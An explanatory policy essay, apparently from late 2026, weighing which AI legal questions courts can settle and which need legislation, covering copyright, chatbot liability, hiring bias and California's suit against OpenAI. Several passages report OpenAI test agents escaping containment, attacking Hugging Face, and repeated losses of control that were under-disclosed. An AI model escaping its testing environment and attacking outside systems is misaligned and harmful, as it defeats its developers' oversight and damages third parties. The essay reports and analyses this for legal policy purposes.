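Anthropic settled, although it had won on training, because the potential damages were so large. For each registered work, copyright law lets a court award at least $750, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without authors having to prove their losses. For 482,000 works, a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled before the trial, which was due to begin in December 2025, and paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

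Alsup's ruling on training is still influential, though one of the company's lawyers overstated a trial judge's authority in saying that it "remains the law today" (quoted in Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). The Copyright Alliance devoted separate sections of its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation to persuading Stein not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. The question could also return to court in California, since some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

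*Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed whether a chatbot app is a product or whether its output is speech. The federal appeals court in Atlanta could have answered both questions for federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Companies have the strongest reasons to settle when a jury might award an enormous or unpredictable sum, as in a class action over pirated books or a suit over a child's death. They are more likely to keep litigating when the ruling matters more to them than the money, as in the case between The New York Times and OpenAI, which both need to know whether training requires a licence. Even these disputes can settle. Universal Music dropped its suit against the song generator Udio in October 2025 as part of an agreement to license its music.

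The law professor Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who are often in court can settle the cases likely to produce unfavorable precedents and fight the ones likely to produce favorable ones. A large AI developer can do this, but a bereaved parent, who will probably sue only once, has little reason to turn down a good offer for the sake of later plaintiffs. If Galanter is right, the appellate precedents on chatbot injuries may come disproportionately from cases that developers expected to win. His argument is weaker for copyright, where publishers and record companies are also often in court.

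### Quicker routes to an appeal

*Ross* reached the Third Circuit through an interlocutory appeal, which takes place before the trial court has finished the case. Federal law allows this if the ruling involves a controlling question of law, there are substantial grounds for disagreement about the answer, and an early appeal may end the case sooner. Few litigants apply for one. No circuit received more than three applications per judgeship in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts.

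The Third Circuit ruled 19 months after Judge Bibas's second decision. Without the early appeal, the parties would first have needed a trial over the remaining headnotes. But in an early appeal, the court reviews only part of the case. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the court is generally limited to the questions the trial judge certified, though it may consider any ground for reversing the decision.

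The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked for the same kind of appeal in June 2026, a year after they lost on fair use. They argued that trial judges had already disagreed on a novel question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. By July there was still no early appeal. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* explains that only the file-sharing claim remained before Chhabria. Unless the plaintiffs get permission to appeal sooner, they normally have to wait until that claim is resolved before appealing the fair use ruling.

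Lin's decision on the proposed classes in *Mobley* could reach an appeals court faster, because a separate federal rule lets the losing side ask for immediate review of whether a case may proceed as a class action. But the Ninth Circuit would then decide how similar the applicants' claims are, and might say little about when a software vendor is liable.

Product liability suits may have another shortcut, because they depend mostly on state law. A federal court can ask a state's highest court a question about that state's law, and the answer binds every other court applying it. California's Supreme Court could settle this way whether a chatbot is a product under California law. But it would have to answer without a full trial, and the federal case would have to wait, often for more than a year.

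This route is also unavailable to most of the judges who have faced the question so far. The highest courts of California, Florida and New York accept such questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges. Conway therefore could not have asked Florida's Supreme Court whether Character A.I. is a product. A party who wants that court's answer has to appeal first and hope the appeals court passes the question on.

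### What courts gain and lose by combining cases

When many plaintiffs sue over the same conduct in different federal districts, a panel of judges can send all the cases to one court for the stages before trial. The panel did this in April 2025 with a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's engineers can now testify once for all the suits, and two judges cannot reach opposite conclusions about the same training run.

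Combining the cases has probably delayed the first ruling. The three authors in *Bartz* sued almost a year after the Authors Guild did and got a fair use decision ten months after filing. Stein has to handle claims from novelists and newspapers, over several generations of models, together, and on 6 November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs.

Moving the suits to one judge also reduces the number of courts that examine the question. Some of the suits against OpenAI began in California, and appeals from those would have gone to the Ninth Circuit. Now that Stein has them, an appeal from his summary judgment will go to the Second Circuit. A single appellate ruling is easier to follow, but if it is wrong, there will be fewer competing decisions to expose the mistake. The Supreme Court also often waits for the circuits to disagree before it takes a case.

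If Stein rules in January 2027 and the Second Circuit takes its median time to decide an appeal, its decision will come around May 2028, four years and eight months after the Authors Guild sued.

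## Which questions can be left to courts, and which need legislation first?

Whether a question can wait for the courts depends on what may go wrong before they rule, and on whether anyone could pay for the damage. If the Second Circuit decides in 2028 that OpenAI should have paid for the books it copied, OpenAI can pay for them then. A 2028 ruling on how OpenAI should have contained its AI agents in 2026 would help much less if a similar escape had already done serious damage in 2027.

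### Why leave anything to courts?

The economist Steven Shavell gave a standard answer in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when companies know more than officials about the risks they create. They are also cheap for the state, which has to act only after somebody gets hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims would probably never sue. AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours lawsuits. But applicants often don't know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to sue, and that is a reason to regulate.

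Broad legal standards also tend to outlast particular technologies. The duty of reasonable care applied to stagecoaches and now applies to chatbots, while a statute that defines its subject precisely can fail to cover later events. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. As enacted, it counted loss of control over a model as such an incident only if somebody died or suffered bodily injury. Less than ten months after the governor signed it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no injuries were reported. SB 53 also covers some models that deceive their developers, so it may still have applied. California's attorney general sued, relying partly on nuisance provisions that date from 1872.

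Judges also learn from disputes that legislators are unlikely to foresee. Few legislators in 2023 would have asked whether an employer can switch off part of a screening program, or whether a mash-up of song lyrics differs from a new lyric, but the first question came up in the suit against Workday and the second in the suit against Anthropic.

Finally, the threat of liability can change companies' behaviour before any ruling. OpenAI and Character Technologies added protections for minors after families sued, although no court had ordered them to. Bad publicity may explain some of this, but that publicity came largely from the lawsuits.

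### From a mail coach to a Buick

The history of product liability supports this optimism up to a point. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. Wright had agreed with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, but he had no contract with the driver, so an English court held that the driver could not sue him. Lord Abinger feared "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if people outside the contract could sue.

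American courts followed *Winterbottom* but made exceptions for dangerous objects, starting with the mislabelled poison of 1852. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel with weak wooden spokes collapsed and threw Donald MacPherson from his car. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to foreseeable users of a product that is dangerous when negligently made. He wrote that precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern conditions. Buick was also liable for a part it had not made, which matters to any company that builds an app on another company's model.

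Strict liability for defective products took longer to establish. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed it in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, but the court did not adopt it until *Greenman* in 1963.

Judges replaced the *Winterbottom* rule fairly soon after cars became common, although *MacPherson* came 74 years after *Winterbottom*. Americans had registered only about 8,000 cars in 1900, compared with more than three million by 1916. But Cardozo's ruling in *MacPherson* bound only New York. In 1915, the Second Circuit had ruled for Cadillac in a similar case about a broken wheel, and it did not reverse itself until 1919. Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946.

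Courts were also better at deciding who should pay than at making cars safer. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions, because collisions were not a car's intended purpose. Congress passed a national vehicle safety act the same year, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968. The court did not abandon *Evans* until 1977. If AI follows this pattern, courts will eventually hold the right parties liable, but legislators or regulators will have to set the safety requirements.

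### Do legislatures keep pace any better?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he divides the problem into two parts: laws are written as if technology stood still, and the institutions that could update them have been slowing down.

This is a serious objection to relying on courts, since a federal suit that goes through a trial and an appeal takes nearly four years at the median rates. However, Marchant's diagnosis covers legislatures and agencies too, and some recent AI laws took longer than that:

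| Law | Proposed | First applies | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | December 2026 | 50 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. California legislated much faster, partly because its legislators had already debated a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A law that passes quickly can still be delayed. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

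Once a statute is in force, it has an advantage over a ruling because it applies immediately to every company it covers and to their future models. Legislators can also let an agency update the details. For example, the European Commission can change the computing threshold above which a model faces the AI Act's strictest duties.

Marchant has long recommended "soft law", such as standards and codes of conduct, as a faster alternative to legislation. In a recent American example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks on 29 September 2026, only about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the accord sets no mandatory timeline and no sanction, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports.

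Critics of adjudication also point to conflicting rulings, and OpenAI may soon face some. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. The eight states that sued in October used the same counsel, and their complaints share much of the same text, but Bernard and Hendrix note that they filed separately. California sued in November, so judges in ten states could reach different conclusions about OpenAI.

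Disagreement between courts can help them correct mistakes. The Second Circuit, for example, corrected its Cadillac ruling after New York's highest court reached a better one. A company that sells the same model everywhere can also usually comply with differing rulings by following the strictest, but not if the orders are incompatible. For instance, one judge might tell OpenAI to keep conversations so that it can detect danger, while another tells it to delete them for privacy.

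### When no defendant could pay

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it could actually pay. Suppose that training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, and that the developer is worth $500 billion:

- The expected harm is $100 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $10 billion.
- The developer's expected liability is only $500 billion ÷ 10,000 = $50 million, because it cannot pay more than it has.

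A $1 billion precaution that removes the risk of disaster is worth $10 billion to society, but a developer that considers only its own liability would refuse to buy it. A severe enough disaster would also leave no court to hear the case.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts use smaller accidents to charge developers for the larger risks they took. Suppose weak safeguards create $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm and also a 50% chance of an accident that causes $50 million in damage. If that accident happened, a court could add $20 billion in punitive damages to the award. The developer would then face an expected cost of $10 billion, equal to the expected harm, and would have a reason to pay for better safeguards. Weil would also make insurance compulsory and impose strict liability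 for training and deploying the most dangerous systems, treating these as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting.

Much of Weil's proposal would probably need legislation. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, while Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 400 times the compensation. Only a legislature can require every developer to buy insurance. Congress did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also capped the industry's liability.

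The probability is also hard to estimate, because there are no accident statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened. A jury needs an estimate to set punitive damages under Weil's proposal, and choosing 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would cut the award by 90%. A regulator may know no more about the probability, but it can require a test or a secure testing environment without estimating it.

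Insurers may not fill the gap. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers have struggled to learn which precautions work and have done little to make their customers more secure. They doubt that AI insurers would do better. Because insurers learn mainly from claims, the argument is convincing for rare catastrophes but less so for ordinary accidents.

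RAND, a research organisation, took a more favourable view of existing law in its 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. It found that developers already face substantial liability if they release models without adequate precautions and large-scale harm follows, though the law is uncertain and differs between states. This supports relying on tort law for a damaging cyberattack, which a rich developer could pay for, but gives little reason to rely on it for harm that exceeds the developer's assets.

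### What legislators have already written down

Legislators have answered some of the questions that American judges are still working through:

| Measure | What it would settle | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Software is a product | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | What developers must document, test and report | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
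| California's SB 53 | The largest developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties in New York | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | How companion chatbots must respond to talk of suicide | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems are products under federal law | Bill in Congress |
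| Federal pre-emption | Whether states may regulate AI development | Executive order in force, no statute |
| American Law Institute's principles | Which liability rules courts should adopt | In drafting |

The Product Liability Directive removes the uncertainty Judge Conway faced in *Garcia* by naming software in its definition of a product. It also lets a court presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, which helps people who cannot explain how a model failed. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person rejected for a job by a biased program has no claim under it. The AI Act does not give victims compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

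Since January 2026, California law has also barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Congress had not passed any general AI regulation by mid-November 2026 (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

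Federal efforts have concentrated on displacing state law, known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year pause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The pause would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, four leading developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the plan within hours.

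The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right about a president acting without Congress. An agency can displace state law, but only if Congress has given it that power. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

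A federal standard could also end some lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court held that a federal rule, which let carmakers introduce airbags gradually, blocked her claim under local tort law. It did so even though the statute said that complying with federal standards did not excuse companies from common-law liability. If Congress wants both federal rules and state tort suits, it will therefore have to say so very clearly.

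The American Law Institute began its project on civil liability for AI in 2024. The project's principles will not be binding, but courts may adopt them, as many adopted the Institute's strict liability rule, section 402A. If the project is finished before the important cases are decided, it could reduce conflicting rulings without legislation.

### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous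 and tested them in a flawed environment.

The product cases would not help California much, because OpenAI had not released these models. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

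The suit shows how quickly a government can get to court. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued less than seven weeks later. None of the statutes in the table above went from proposal to application nearly as fast. But filing a complaint is much easier than winning a judgment, and OpenAI can contest every point.

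The case has already revealed that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says the company withheld details of the rest, and a lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order the company to disclose them. But a broader reporting law could have revealed those incidents before anyone had to sue, perhaps before the attack.

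The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counts each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, the total is about $400,000. If it finds that OpenAI's safety promises misled a million Californians and counts each person, the total is $5 billion. A California appeals court used a similar method in 2022 to uphold about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting its deceptive marketing messages individually.

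The state also wants an order that makes OpenAI change how it tests models. OpenAI can answer that it already has, since it has announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That objection is a weak legal defence but a reasonable argument for legislation, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

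### Can a court halt frontier development?

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had filed a much more ambitious suit in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously direct research into more capable ones.

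The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property, and they say they diverted resources from other work. That argument has a better chance in a California court than in a federal one. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, in a suit by a medical association against the insurer Aetna. The Second Circuit rejected a housing group's version of the argument in *CoreLogic*.

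Courts are wary of stopping a project because of a disaster that may never happen. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, because they feared it would create a black hole. They lost, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. The AI suit has a stronger factual basis, because agents have already escaped and company leaders themselves describe the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Swenson. Still, lawyers doubt that such suits will succeed, according to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

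The closest encouraging precedent for the nonprofits is probably *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975). A mining company was dumping waste with asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, and scientists could not say how harmful it was. The trial judge shut the plant. The Eighth Circuit agreed that the dumping had to stop, but gave the company time to find another disposal method. The court could act on an uncertain risk because Congress had passed a pollution law covering discharges that endanger health. California judges have no comparable statute for deciding how much risk from AI is too much.

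Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to write the order. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at writing, and the parties would argue over whether it is "more capable". The order would also not cover developers that are not defendants, including the Chinese ones. California judges can decline to grant orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would draw them into complex economic policy, and the defendants will almost certainly ask the judge to decline this one.

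The companies also risk antitrust suits if they agree among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the plaintiffs call an illegal restraint of competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. These plaintiffs want to punish a slowdown, while another group wants to compel one. A trial judge who hears only one of the two cases cannot resolve that conflict, but Congress can, by deciding whether a slowdown is desirable and, if so, exempting it from antitrust law.

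### Fast forecasts and slow institutions

How urgent legislation is depends partly on how fast AI will change things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A federal suit filed today would probably not reach trial by then.

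In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that it will affect society more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. Hospitals, banks and employers have to rearrange their work before a better model makes much difference. If they are right, disputes will arrive gradually and courts will have more time to learn from them.

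Kapoor and his co-authors have a strong case for harms that depend on adoption. A hiring model cannot reject applicants until employers use it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer had adopted the models behind them, so slow adoption by institutions gave Hugging Face no protection. Kapoor and his co-authors also want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This supports acting early on security, even on their slower timetable.

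The new Congress meets in January 2027. If it passed a law as quickly as California passed SB 53, the law would apply in early 2028, after the period that most worries the AI Futures Project's forecasters. If their forecast is right, protection in 2027 would have to come mainly from laws already in force, voluntary commitments and emergency court orders.

Their forecast also changed a lot in a short time. Previously, even the member who expected such AI soonest saw only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. A legislature that distrusts such dates can tie duties to what a model can do, so that they apply whenever the ability appears. It can also start with measures that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Requiring incident reports, for example, would then waste some staff time, while a ban on development could delay useful medicines.

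### Which questions can wait?

Shavell's criteria suggest asking whether the harm can be undone, whether money can compensate for it, and whether it happens often and visibly enough to produce lawsuits.

| Question | Can it be undone? | Can money compensate? | Will there be enough cases? | If the AI Futures Project is right | If Kapoor and his co-authors are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is training on copyrighted works fair use? | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Can wait | Can wait |
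| Who answers for a false statement by a chatbot? | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Can wait | Can wait |
| Is a developer liable for biased hiring? | Partly | Mostly | Only if records survive | Record-keeping law now, the rest can wait | The same |
| What must a chatbot do for a user at risk of suicide? | No | No | Yes | Basic safeguards by law now | Basic safeguards by law now, details from courts |
| How must developers contain agents in testing? | Often | Often, so far | Only if victims and officials find out | Reporting and security rules now | Reporting rules now, courts can develop the rest |
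| What if a model could cause mass deaths? | No | No | No | Legislation is overdue | Legislation first, with more time to design it |

Copyright is the clearest example of a question that can be left to the courts. A developer that loses can pay compensation, even a very large amount, as the settlement in *Bartz* shows. Waiting is riskier for a novelist who loses readers to AI-generated books while the courts debate market dilution. If the faster forecast is right, much of that harm could occur before any appellate ruling, but a court could still award money for it.

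Hiring bias needs both courts and legislation. Courts can decide whether a developer is an employer's agent, but only if applicants can find out that a model rejected them. A law could require employers to keep records of their prompts and model versions, and to tell applicants that they used AI. This would help applicants bring cases while leaving courts to decide who is liable. California's requirement that employers keep hiring data for four years is a partial example.

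Suicides linked to chatbots are harder to assign to either courts or legislatures. There are enough lawsuits for courts to develop the law, but each one requires a death or serious injury first. A rule as simple as requiring referral to a crisis line shouldn't wait for those lawsuits, and California has already passed legislation on companion chatbots. Courts are better placed to decide subtler questions, such as when a chatbot's flattery counts as a product defect, because a legislature would have to guess at the wording.

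The tests conflict most over the containment of agents. The July attack did limited damage, and Hugging Face could be compensated for it, so a court can handle that incident. But the same failure in a more capable system could cause harm that no company could pay for. Weil would have courts raise damages in the smaller cases to account for that risk. Courts currently lack clear authority to do this, so even his court-based approach would need legislation first.
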